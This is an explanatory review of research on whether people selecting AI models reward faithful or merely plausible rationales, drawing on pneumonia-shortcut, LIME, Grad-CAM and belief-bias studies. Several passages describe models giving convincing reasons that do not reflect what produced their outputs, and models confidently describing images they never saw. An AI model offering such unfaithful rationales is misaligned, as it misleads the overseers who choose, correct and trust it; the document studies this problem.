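# Do people choose faithful or merely plausible rationales when selecting among AI models?

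## Faithful, plausible and correct: three properties of a stated reason

A rationale is any reason that an AI model, or a tool applied to the model, gives for an output. It can be a few highlighted words, a shaded region of an image, a paragraph of justification or several pages of step-by-step text. Researchers who produce and study rationales call their field explainable AI, or XAI. The field exists because modern models are hard to inspect. Even a modest neural network for reading chest X-rays contains about seven million learned numbers, and nobody can tell the reason for an output just by looking at them. So the overseer, the person or sometimes the automated judge who decides which model or answer to accept, often relies on the rationales that come with the answers.

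Whether it is wise to choose a model by its stated reasons depends on three properties that are easy to confuse. A rationale is faithful if it reports what actually produced the model's output. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Reasoning is correct if it is sound and reaches the right answer. Correctness is a property of the model's reasoning, not its rationale, so a faithful rationale can report incorrect reasoning.

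### Two models, one reason

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Model A uses the lung, while Model B uses a marking that technicians at one particular hospital leave on their films. The marking predicts pneumonia fairly well because that hospital sees far more pneumonia than the others. Given the same film, both models output "pneumonia" with the stated reason "opacity in the lower lobe". An opacity is a whitish patch of the kind an infection causes.

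| | Model A | Model B | Can the overseer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Yes |
| Stated reason | Opacity in the lower lobe | Opacity in the lower lobe | Yes |
| Plausible? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What produced the answer | The lung | The hospital marking | No |
| Faithful? | Yes | No | No |
| Correct reasoning? | Yes | No | No |
| Accuracy at a new hospital | Holds up | Drops | Only by testing there |

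The overseer could ask a radiologist to confirm that the patch is on the film, but this would check only a claim about the patient. Even if the patch is real, Model B may have ignored it. If Model B had given its true reason, "metal marker in the top corner", the rationale would have been faithful but implausible. It would also have been far more useful to the hospital than the rationale about the patch. Yet an overseer who rewards convincing reasons would reject Model B for giving that reason and keep it if it cited the patch.

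Model B is close to something real. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the films carried a pneumonia label, at the NIH 1.2%. A network could tell which of the two a film came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the image at all, gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.)

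The researchers then set the pneumonia rates in the training data themselves. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on new films from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on films from a third hospital system, in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new films from those two hospitals and 0.641 on the Indiana films. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that set held only 39 pneumonia cases. But an overseer who saw only the scores from the original two hospitals would have picked the second network, which was probably worse for use anywhere else. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes the same pattern in COVID-19 models, which lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals.

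Those pneumonia networks produced only scores. Newer models also write explanations, which makes the problem worse. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described nonexistent visual details more than 60% of the time. The team also trained a small text-only model on a large set of chest X-ray questions, again without images. On held-out questions it beat every leading model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. Its answers were mostly right and its reasons read well, but those reasons could not have come from looking at an X-ray. Training can reduce the problem. Across ten base models, the recipe in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) cut the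 rate of such answers from 45–88% to 3–18%, though the retrained models also declined some questions whose images were fine.

### The kinds of rationale

Highlights mark the parts of an input that supposedly mattered. LIME, introduced in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), is a well-known tool for making them. For a text, LIME makes many copies with random words removed, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The words with the largest weights become the highlight. LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f in the neighbourhood π of the input, and Ω penalises complexity. This explicitly trades faithfulness against readability, and the faithfulness is local, meaning that g imitates f near this one input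 and perhaps nowhere else.

Other systems build the highlight into the model. A first component selects some words, and a second component predicts from those words alone. The highlight counts as faithful by the usual standard because the predictor saw nothing else, but it can omit the word that determined the prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates this with an invented review by someone who enjoyed a film about the history of Iran and was disappointed only that it was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it chooses the label "negative" and passes on the word "disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, even though "Iran" is not in the highlight.

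A post-hoc justification is an argument for an answer, written after the answer was fixed, and nothing guarantees that it is faithful. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) explain that language models are good at writing such justifications because they learn from enormous amounts of human text, and then from human raters who reward answers that seem coherent. Both steps favour plausible explanations, and neither compares the explanation with the computation that produced the answer.

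A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Because the trace comes first, it can influence the answer, which a post-hoc justification cannot. However, *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a trace may be a valid derivation of the answer without being the computation the model performed, and that it may omit factors that affected the result. Some products show users only a summary of the trace, which may omit more. A summary could also match its trace perfectly while the trace itself is unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry about using language models to put the output of other explanation tools into words, which can leave out causes or invent them.

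### Three decisions that are easy to run together

The first decision is whether to accept a single answer, and this is the decision most user studies measure. For example, in the reader study of *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), full reasoning traces raised expert radiologists' confidence and cut the time they needed to finish a report. Higher confidence is useful only if the answers were correct, and it doesn't show whether the traces were faithful.

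The second is which of two answers to prefer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that could revise their answers with help from two AI systems. When agreement did not settle a conflict, the teams relied on their own knowledge of the subject 75.2% of the time and ended up right in 90.9% of those cases. They relied on the models' explanations 9.8% of the time and ended up right in 83.3% of those cases. The gap in accuracy is hard to interpret because the questions may have been of different kinds, but people seem to judge an answer mostly by what they already know, when they know something about the subject.

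The third decision, model selection, is which model to deploy, recommend or keep training. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and noted that practitioners often have to pick one model from several. They make a good case for using explanations here. In one dataset, the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A model that exploits this will score very well on test data from the same source, but a faithful highlight on the ID number would reveal the problem.

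Evidence about one kind of decision does not automatically apply to another. If fluent reasons make people accept 10% more answers from both Model A and Model B, acceptance rises without changing the choice between the models. People can also sensibly prefer one answer to another when both are wrong. Selecting a model means predicting the quality of answers nobody has seen yet, so the overseer has to generalise from a sample, and that generalisation depends on the process that actually produces the answers. Public leaderboards blur the distinction between preferring an answer and selecting a model, since they combine many votes on pairs of answers into a ranking of models.

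### Where the distinction comes from

Herman (2017) gave an early statement of the problem in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, which distinguishes "descriptive" explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user's knowledge and preferences. Herman worried about testing explanations on people. Users trust models that fit their expectations, so when a user misunderstands the problem, the test will at some point reward explanations for matching that misunderstanding. Publication amplifies the effect, because methods that score well get published and other researchers copy them. This argument already concerns selection, but among explanation methods rather than models.

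The terms now in use owe much to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, who trace "faithful" itself to a 1985 paper. They ask the reader to imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and who takes the reason for the model's own. A plausible and unfaithful reason may then be the worst case of all. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading: anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need the explanation. Human ratings, on this view, always measure plausibility. (Researchers test faithfulness by other means, such as covering part of an X-ray, as *CheXthought* (2026) does, to see whether the output changes.)

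In their most useful thought experiment, which concerns studies where explanations help people, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, even though none of the highlights reflects how the model reached its answer. Better decisions therefore show that the plausibility of an explanation tracks accuracy in that system, which is useful, but not that the explanation is faithful.

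Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. For example, the pneumonia network that Zech's team trained on both hospitals at their natural rates of pneumonia scored 0.931 on films from those hospitals, well above the 0.861 achievable from the hospital's identity alone. It presumably used both the hospital's identity and signs of disease, so "opacity in the lower lobe" would have been a partly faithful reason for its predictions.

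### Is plausibility a fair aim?

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, hold that a good model should convince its users as well as predict accurately. They distinguish this quality, plausibility, from comprehensibility (whether a user can apply the model without mistakes) and justifiability (whether the model fits existing knowledge). For example, a model that always predicts the most common outcome is easy to understand, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, treat plausibility as important, because a faithful explanation does not help clinicians act if they cannot follow it, but not as indispensable.

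Teaching is the most natural case for plausibility. Agarwal and colleagues describe a student who asks a model for the value of 5!. The model may have memorised the answer, but saying so would teach the student nothing, whereas 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 is what the student needs. They contrast this with a model that predicts epilepsy. It cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, which reassures the physician, but relies on the number of days since the last visit. In that case they insist on faithfulness. The contrast seems right, but the factorial example works because the derivation is correct, and an equally convincing wrong derivation would mislead the student. Teaching can therefore do without faithfulness, but it needs explanations that are correct as well as plausible.

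The fullest argument against using plausibility to judge explanations is *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023). Of 181 papers that proposed an explanation method and tested it quantitatively, 68 used plausibility as a criterion, more than used any other. The paper argues that this is a problem even if the explanations are reasonably faithful, because models make mistakes and a method tuned for plausibility will explain those mistakes convincingly too.

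According to one of its theorems, if plausibility is unrelated to whether the answer is right, a person working with the model can never beat the better of the two working alone. In a simple version of the argument, the person accepts the model's answer with probability a and otherwise uses their own judgement, and acceptance is unrelated to who is right. The accuracy of the pair is then a × (model's accuracy) + (1 − a) × (person's accuracy). If the model is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, the pair's accuracy is between 70% and 80% for every value of a. To get above 80%, the person has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, so the explanations of right answers have to look better. The paper therefore allows plausibility as an intermediate step if developers tie it to correctness. The theorem covers only single answers, not the choice of a model.

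Jacovi and Goldberg object on ethical grounds to building systems to give plausible explanations. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, but such a system is designed to persuade them. When the system's answer is wrong, Jacovi and Goldberg compare the result to a lie, when it could have been an innocent mistake.

Later work discusses what a plausible rationale can be good for. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, writes about models that explain human choices, but the same rule applies here, that a convincing rationale should be credited only as convincing and any claim about causes needs separate evidence. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat a model's self-explanations as arguments to weigh, not as reports of its reasoning. They add that plausibility depends on the reader, since technical language that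 impresses a patient may seem like nonsense to a doctor. Yet they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which is hard to reconcile with treating explanations as arguments, because where an argument came from hardly matters if a doctor can check it against the film and the patient's history.

Separating the decision to accept an answer from the decision to choose a model removes most of the awkwardness. A reader with enough expertise can judge an argument for a single answer on its merits, so Model B's sentence about the lower lobe may be a good reason to treat this patient. It is no reason to buy Model B, because an overseer choosing a model needs to know what will produce its next thousand answers.

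## Picking the better of two models from their explanations

Several research groups have run experiments on how people choose between models. They show people explanations of the outputs of models whose accuracy on new data is already known, and ask which model will do better in use. The question has a right answer, so these experiments measure model selection directly, unlike studies of trust in single answers.

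### A classifier that reads the headers

The best-known of these experiments comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort messages from old internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". It was right on 94.0% of held-out messages, partly because it used clues unrelated to either subject. The word "Posting", which belongs to the message header, appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism group. The names of frequent posters also indicate the group. The researchers removed many of these clues by hand and trained a second classifier on the cleaned data, which was right on only 88.6% of the held-out messages. They then tested both classifiers on 819 web pages from each category. The first was right on 57.3% of the pages and the second on 69.0%.

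An overseer relying on test accuracy would therefore deploy the wrong classifier. To see whether explanations could prevent this, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw six messages, with up to six highlighted words from each classifier side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. Singh reports in the talk *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions* that the best version had a success rate of 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

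In that version, a procedure selected the messages. It gives each word j an importance I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|), where W_ij is the weight of word j in the explanation of message i. It then adds messages one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most importance from words not yet shown. This method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. People who saw randomly chosen messages did much worse, so an overseer who reads only a few explanations should consider how they were chosen.

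The experiment had no group that saw the messages and predictions without highlights, so it is hard to say how much the highlights contributed. Ribeiro and colleagues mention earlier research in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this dataset and still missed the problem. They also ran a before-and-after test on a single image classifier, which they had deliberately trained to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow in the picture. Of 27 graduate students and professors, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing its explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. This test measured trust in one model rather than a choice between two, but it suggests that people learned something new from the highlights.

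The likeliest explanation for the 89% is that the highlights were roughly faithful and that the flaw looked silly once people saw it. Both conditions matter, since faithful highlights might not have put anyone off if the flawed classifier had relied on words that sound religious. The evidence that the highlights were faithful comes from models simple enough to list the features they use, where LIME recovered more than 90% of the important ones. The newsgroup classifier was of a more complicated type, with no such list to check against.

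### Same answer, different reasons

People who choose between two models may prefer the one that gives better answers. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a tool for shading the parts of an image that matter to a network, ruled this out by showing workers only cases where both networks gave the same answer. The networks were VGG-16, which scored 79.09 out of 100 on a standard object-recognition test, and AlexNet, which scored 69.20. Fifty-four workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average rating was 1.00 with an older shading tool, Guided Backpropagation, and 1.27 with the new one, Guided Grad-CAM.

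A companion paper, also called *Grad-CAM* (2016), scored the tools for faithfulness and rated Guided Grad-CAM higher than Guided Backpropagation. So the more faithful tool also led people to favour the better network more strongly. This is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of tools and one pair of networks. Guided Grad-CAM also made it easier for people to recognise which object the network had found, which might explain the difference just as well as faithfulness does.

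Picking the better model was harder with text. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, trained two networks to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, but stopped training one of them early. The networks' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and misses, were 0.90 and 0.81. Workers saw a review that both networks had classified the same way, with the three pieces of text that mattered most to each network, and said which network was more reasonable. The study compared nine tools for selecting these pieces, two of which selected them at random. A confident right choice scored +1, a confident wrong choice −1 and no preference 0. The best tool averaged 0.07 and the random ones 0.02, a difference that was not statistically significant. There was also little agreement among the workers.

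The results were a little better for abstracts of scientific papers, where the readers were students and graduates in technical subjects and the weaker network had trained on a narrow range of topics. Two tools scored 0.24 and 0.22 when both networks had classified the abstract correctly, but −0.01 and −0.10 when both were wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that the evidence for a wrong answer usually looks unconvincing, even when a good network gives it. If so, explanations of mistakes may be a poor guide to which model is better, although overseers want to understand mistakes most.

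They also found that the display influenced people's choices. When two explanations made about equally good sense, people preferred the one with more highlighted text. This probably lowered the scores of one tool, which imitates the network with a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) and tends to show fewer pieces of text for the better network. Its average on the abstracts was −0.13, so readers leaned towards the worse network. Participants also said they sometimes marked an explanation down when its highlight ran awkwardly across the end of a sentence.

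### Belief bias

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) offers an explanation from psychology for why the newsgroup comparison was so much easier than the one with Amazon reviews. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of by whether its logic holds. For example, "no animals can fly" and "all birds are animals" together imply that no birds can fly. The same argument about cats is equally valid, but people reject the one about birds more often because they know that birds fly.

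Psychologists usually attribute the bias to fast, intuitive thinking, and time pressure makes the bias stronger. Crowd workers have a reason to hurry, since they earn more per hour by finishing sooner. Neutral material such as Wikipedia passages may also strengthen the bias, because people tend to reason more carefully about content they find threatening or offensive.

In model selection, belief bias means that a reader can pick the model whose highlights fit their expectations without learning anything else about either model. Anyone who knows that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism can choose correctly between the newsgroup classifiers. The reader's beliefs were right in that case, and González and colleagues accept that such biases are not necessarily bad. They object to the conclusions researchers draw. Almost any highlighting tool that lets a strange model look strange will pass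 a test that only compares that model with a sensible one.

### A strong model, a medium model and an odd one

González and colleagues therefore added a harder comparison. They used three models that answer a question by marking a few words in a Wikipedia passage. The strong model was BERT, an early language model, trained on a large collection of such questions. It had an F1 of 0.79. The medium model was a smaller one trained to imitate BERT, and it scored about 20 F1 points lower. The odd model was BERT trained to mark the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appears. It learned this rule well but scored only 0.17 on the actual task.

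The researchers compared two ways of choosing which words to highlight. The "gradients" method measures how much the model's output would change if a word's numerical representation changed very slightly. "Integrated gradients" adds up many such measurements along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one, which corrects some known flaws of a single measurement. In theory, integrated gradients is the better method. They kept the ten highest-scoring words under each method.

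Forty-eight Mechanical Turk workers judged 30 questions each, for 1,440 judgments. For each question, they saw the strong model's highlights next to those of one of the other two models, in random order, and picked the model they thought would perform better. The researchers had told them that the highlights were the words that were important to the model.

| Comparison | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
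|---|---|---|
| Strong model against odd model | 89% correct | 95% correct |
| Strong model against medium model | 85% correct | 52% correct |

The difference between 89% and 95% was not statistically significant, but the difference between 85% and 52% clearly was. With integrated gradients, people choosing between the strong and medium models did only about as well as chance, even though the 20-point gap between the models is large. Each condition had only about a dozen people, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but a few careless workers could hardly have produced a difference of 33 points.

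After each choice, the workers wrote down how the worse model would fail, and the researchers sorted all 1,440 comments by hand. When the odd model was in the comparison, 70–80% of the comments were generic, such as "Model B is wrong and model A is correct". With the medium model and integrated gradients, half of the comments complained about irrelevant highlighted words. With gradients, about 15% did, and half were generic.

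Many of these generic comments are about answers rather than reasons. In this task the right answer is somewhere in the passage and the highlights often include it, so a worker can find the answer and check which model highlighted it. One comment read "Model A does not highlight the right answer". Some of the workers' success therefore probably came from their own ability to answer the questions. *Grad-CAM* avoided this problem by keeping the predictions identical.

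Nobody measured which highlighting method was more faithful to these models, so the 52% is hard to interpret. The strong model may use words that look irrelevant to people, in which case integrated gradients was accurate and people counted those words against the better model. Or integrated gradients may have picked up noise, in which case people were right to find it useless. The 85% is just as ambiguous, since the gradients method may have described both models accurately or may just have made the better one look sensible. González and colleagues leave the question open, but suggest that an engineer who knows neural networks might find integrated gradients more useful than crowd workers did. Only experiments that deliberately vary faithfulness can distinguish between these interpretations.

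### Guessing what a model will answer

The same paper includes a second experiment, on a task called forward prediction. Instead of choosing a model, participants read a question and a passage and tried to guess the words that the model would mark, whether or not those words were the right answer. They then saw the model's real answer before moving on, so they had a chance to learn. The experiment collected about 4,300 guesses from 123 people. Some passages contained an added distractor sentence, which tends to fool models but not people. Leaving out each person's first 15 questions as practice, the guesses matched the model's answer this often:

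| Model and passages | No highlights | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd model, ordinary passages | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Odd model, distractors added | 12% | 72% | 63% |
| Strong model, ordinary passages | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Strong model, distractors added | 38% | 49% | 52% |

Without highlights, people guessing the odd model's answers on ordinary passages gave the true answer 48% of the time and the model's answer 16%. They kept answering the question themselves and did not learn the model's simple rule, even though they saw its output after every guess. With gradient highlights, they gave the true answer only 6% of the time, because the highlights had persuaded them to stop assuming that the model would answer as they did.

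Integrated gradients worked better for the strong model, but gradients worked better for the odd one. A researcher who tested only the strong model, as earlier studies typically did, would have recommended integrated gradients, which was the worse method for the model people most needed help to understand. People also took longer to get used to integrated gradients. When the practice questions are included, their score with integrated gradients for the odd model on ordinary passages falls from 58% to 34%, while their score with gradients falls only from 69% to 64%.

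These gains don't prove that people understood the models. Ten highlighted words narrow down where the answer can be, so a participant can do well by picking a likely phrase from among them.

### Do explanations beat having none?

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave an extreme example of this kind of leak. If a tool always shades the top half of a picture when a model detects a bird, and the bottom half when it doesn't, people can predict the model's output perfectly while learning nothing about how it works. They therefore showed some participants explanations only while those participants were learning about the models, and showed others explanations throughout. They also included a group that saw no explanations, which the newsgroup experiment lacked.

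The 43 participants, all with some experience of machine learning, compared two models meant to detect buses and trains. One model had been trained on mislabelled data, so it had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants first studied 32 images with both models' predictions and confidence, then answered 15 questions. In three, they chose which model they would deploy at a station, given the kind of error the company most wanted to avoid. In the other twelve, they chose which model was more likely to be right about a particular image.

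People without explanations got 67.8% right, and none of the six groups with explanations differed significantly from that. The researchers designed an artificial "oracle" explanation in which the difference between the two models' shading always revealed the correct answer, but even people who had it throughout scored only 75.6%. Of the people who saw oracle explanations, 41.7% noticed the real flaw, describing one model's mistakes on cars or other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of those who saw no explanations. Noticing the flaw didn't reliably lead people to the right choice, perhaps because some saw it as a minor detail.

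With about six people in each group, this experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The scores for one tool, SmoothGrad, show how noisy the results were. People who saw SmoothGrad's shading only while learning got 80.0% right, the best score of all, while people who saw it throughout got 48.9%, the worst. The 48.9% result narrowly missed the strict significance threshold that the researchers had set to allow for multiple comparisons. Still, the baseline of 67.8% shows that people can learn a fair amount about two models by watching what they get right and wrong, and explanations have to improve on that. The lack of a clear benefit also fits *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), which found that explanations did not significantly change people's trust in a model, whether they came from an accurate model, came from an inaccurate one or were random.

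### Asking questions about the highlights

People may choose badly because they don't understand what the highlights mean. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussing the highlights with a chatbot would help. The 60 participants, none of whom had done research on explainable AI, looked at five images and were asked to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers. The classifiers were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% accurate, but all three gave the same answer on all five images, so participants could compare them only by their explanations.

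After this first attempt, a third of the participants spent 15 minutes reading about the explanations on their own. Another third discussed them with LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images and text. The rest talked to EMCEE, a version of LLaVA that the researchers had trained on conversations it generated, with a filter to remove false statements. Then everyone chose again. Each participant saw only one of four highlighting tools.

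| Tool | Correct before | After reading | After LLaVA-1.5 | After EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36% | 32% | 44% | 52% |
| Grad-CAM | 76–80% | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 20–24% | 24% | 28% | 44% |
| SHAP | 44–48% | 48% | 60% | 80% |

Guessing would give 33%, and each figure comes from only five people. Even so, EMCEE produced the largest improvement with all four tools, while reading alone barely helped. The choice of tool mattered even more. Grad-CAM's broad shading worked well from the start, and integrated gradients came last, as it did in the harder comparison by González and colleagues.

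Zhang and colleagues chose images for which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable-looking explanations, so picking the model whose reasons looked best was the winning strategy by design. The result is therefore not evidence that people who understand explanations choose better models. The choice of images suited the study's purpose, which was to test whether people could read the highlights, and the researchers say that such explanations are not always faithful and don't always help with choosing a model. If the weakest classifier's highlights had looked the most reasonable, the same 15 minutes of conversation might have led people to pick it more often.

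The conversations also made people trust the explanations more. In the group that discussed SHAP with EMCEE, average trust rose from 4.2 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Three annotators later checked a sample of EMCEE's replies and rated 80–87% of them factually correct, depending on the type of question. Participants therefore came to trust SHAP's explanations more partly through EMCEE's replies, some of which were wrong.

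### Better comparisons

González and colleagues propose several ways to keep belief bias from determining the result. Researchers can include models of different quality and passages with distractors, as their own study did. They can remove ambiguous questions, since people resolve ambiguity in favour of what they already believe. They can remove time limits and pay for accuracy instead of speed. They can also invent a domain about which nobody has beliefs, as in earlier studies where participants judged recommendations of recipes and medicines for aliens.

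*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) used a simpler control for forward prediction with images. Half of the model's predictions that people had to guess were wrong, so anyone who simply named the object in the picture would score 50%, and only a higher score counted as understanding the model. One group also received uninformative explanations, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one at all. The random highlights in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's experiment served the same purpose.

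The invented domains have a drawback for studying how people choose which model to deploy, because they remove the overseer's best tool, knowledge of the subject. That knowledge exposed the flawed newsgroup classifier, and a radiologist choosing between pneumonia models will rightly use what they know about lungs. It seems better to let participants use their knowledge and vary whether it leads them to the right model.

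Testing whether people choose faithful or merely plausible rationales requires pairs in which the better model gives the stranger reasons. None of these experiments deliberately included such a pair, although the decision-tree explanations came close by accident, and readers who saw them leaned towards the worse network. This missing evidence matters more for models that write their own reasons, because a developer can train a bad language model to write good explanations, whereas a highlighting tool applies the same calculation to good and bad models. People who vote between chatbots already choose on the basis of such text, but they also see the answers, length and style, so we can't tell from their votes alone how much the reasons influenced them.

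## Whether people reward faithfulness when it is set apart from plausibility

To find out whether people reward faithfulness itself, researchers have to vary it separately from plausibility, and few have tried. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) reviews experiments on trust in AI systems with explanations and reports that almost none examined the effect of fidelity, another word for faithfulness.

In some existing experiments, participants see a faithfulness score next to each explanation, while in others they have to infer faithfulness from the explanation itself. An overseer reading a chatbot's reasons normally has no score, but experiments that provide one are still useful because they show whether people would care about faithfulness if they knew how faithful an explanation was.

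### Doctors, students and a printed score

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct experiment. The researchers asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine that a company or regulator had hired them to help decide which image classifiers to recommend. For each classifier, participants saw one image, a highlighted region that supposedly explained the output, and a faithfulness score. They then chose one of five answers, scored from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it). Because participants decided whether to recommend a model, the task is closer to model selection than those in most trust studies, although they judged the models one at a time.

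The researchers invented the classifiers and the explanations. They drew the highlights in Adobe Illustrator, assigned very high or very low scores such as 0.95 and 0.05, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate. This let them vary whether a highlight was faithful independently of whether it agreed with what experts know about the subject. Such agreement is a large part of what makes an explanation plausible to an expert.

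The faithfulness measure is called an F-score, but it is unrelated to the F1 score for accuracy. It compares the real model with a simple imitation of it, like the one LIME fits, on slightly altered copies of the input. The score is the share of copies on which the two give the same or nearly the same output. At a score of 0.05 they almost never agree, so people can learn very little about the real model from the highlight.

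The three tasks were telling male monarch butterflies from female ones, telling monarchs from a similar species called the viceroy, and telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell the sexes apart, which made the students the experts on that task. They taught both groups to recognise the two species. They taught neither group to read the X-rays, so the doctors were the experts on that task.

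The table gives the average gaps in trust. The middle two columns show how much more people trusted a model when its highlight was in the right place, and the last two show how much more they trusted it when its faithfulness score was high.

| Group and task | Right place, high score | Right place, low score | High score, right place | High score, wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: students, butterfly sex | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
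| Experts: both groups, butterfly species | 1.25 and 1.63 | 0.95 and 1.47 | 0.30 and 0.05 | 0 and −0.11 |
| Experts: doctors, X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Laypeople: doctors, butterfly sex | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Laypeople: students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Experts cared a lot about where the highlight was. All eight of their gaps for location were statistically significant, but none of the eight for the faithfulness score were. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats".

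When a printed low score warned experts that a highlight was unfaithful, they still trusted the model 0.95 to 1.47 points more if the highlight was in the right place. That is 61% to 90% of the gap they showed for faithful highlights. An expert who took the score seriously would have ignored the location of an unfaithful highlight, because it is no evidence about the model. Their response looks like belief bias, and it is the clearest evidence so far that people reward plausible rationales over faithful ones.

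The experts may have given the score some weight. On the X-rays, doctors trusted a model 0.82 points more when a highlight in the right place also had a high score. This fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.0026), and a larger study might well confirm it. When the highlight was in the wrong place, the score made almost no difference. That is reasonable if the highlight is faithful, because a model that really looks at the wrong part of the film has a serious flaw. It is harder to justify if the highlight is unfaithful, although a hospital might sensibly reject any product with useless explanations.

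Han and colleagues ran 36 tests and divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 36 to allow for chance findings. They report the result as 0.0001, but it is 0.0014. They evidently used the correct number, since they mark p-values as high as 0.00077 as significant. At 0.0001, three of the eight expert results would not be significant. Their appendix also lists nearly identical test statistics for the doctors' X-ray judgments and one group's butterfly judgments, although the gaps differ, so one set is probably a copying error. Neither problem matters much to the finding about experts, because the gaps for location are large in every group.

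Some machine learning practitioners, like newcomers to the field, choose by plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a study of 25 practitioners, 32% of whom chose an explanation method because its explanations were plausible.

### Do laypeople follow the score?

Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, though on much weaker evidence. Only one of the four lay gaps for the score was significant. This was the gap of 0.80 for doctors who judged butterflies with the highlight in the wrong place, and it would not have been significant at the researchers' printed threshold of 0.0001. The other gap for doctors, 0.45, was in the same direction. Students looking at X-rays barely responded to the score or to anything else, as one would expect of people who can't read an X-ray and have only an unfamiliar number to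 go on.

The largest response to the score in the study, 0.82, came from experts, the doctors on X-rays. So it isn't clear that laypeople use the score more than experts do. To show that, one would have to compare the two groups' gaps directly, and none of the 36 tests does this. The tests that compare the groups cover only average trust in each kind of model. For example, experts trusted models with faithful highlights in the right place about 0.9 points more than laypeople did, on both the butterflies and the X-rays.

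Han and colleagues' definition of a layperson is also puzzling. They write that they kept only laypeople who classified all four images incorrectly. Someone guessing between two options has a one-in-sixteen chance of getting all four wrong, so this rule should have removed nearly everyone. But the averages and p-values fit groups of about 20 doctors and all 22 students. The actual rule was probably looser, perhaps removing only people who classified all four correctly.

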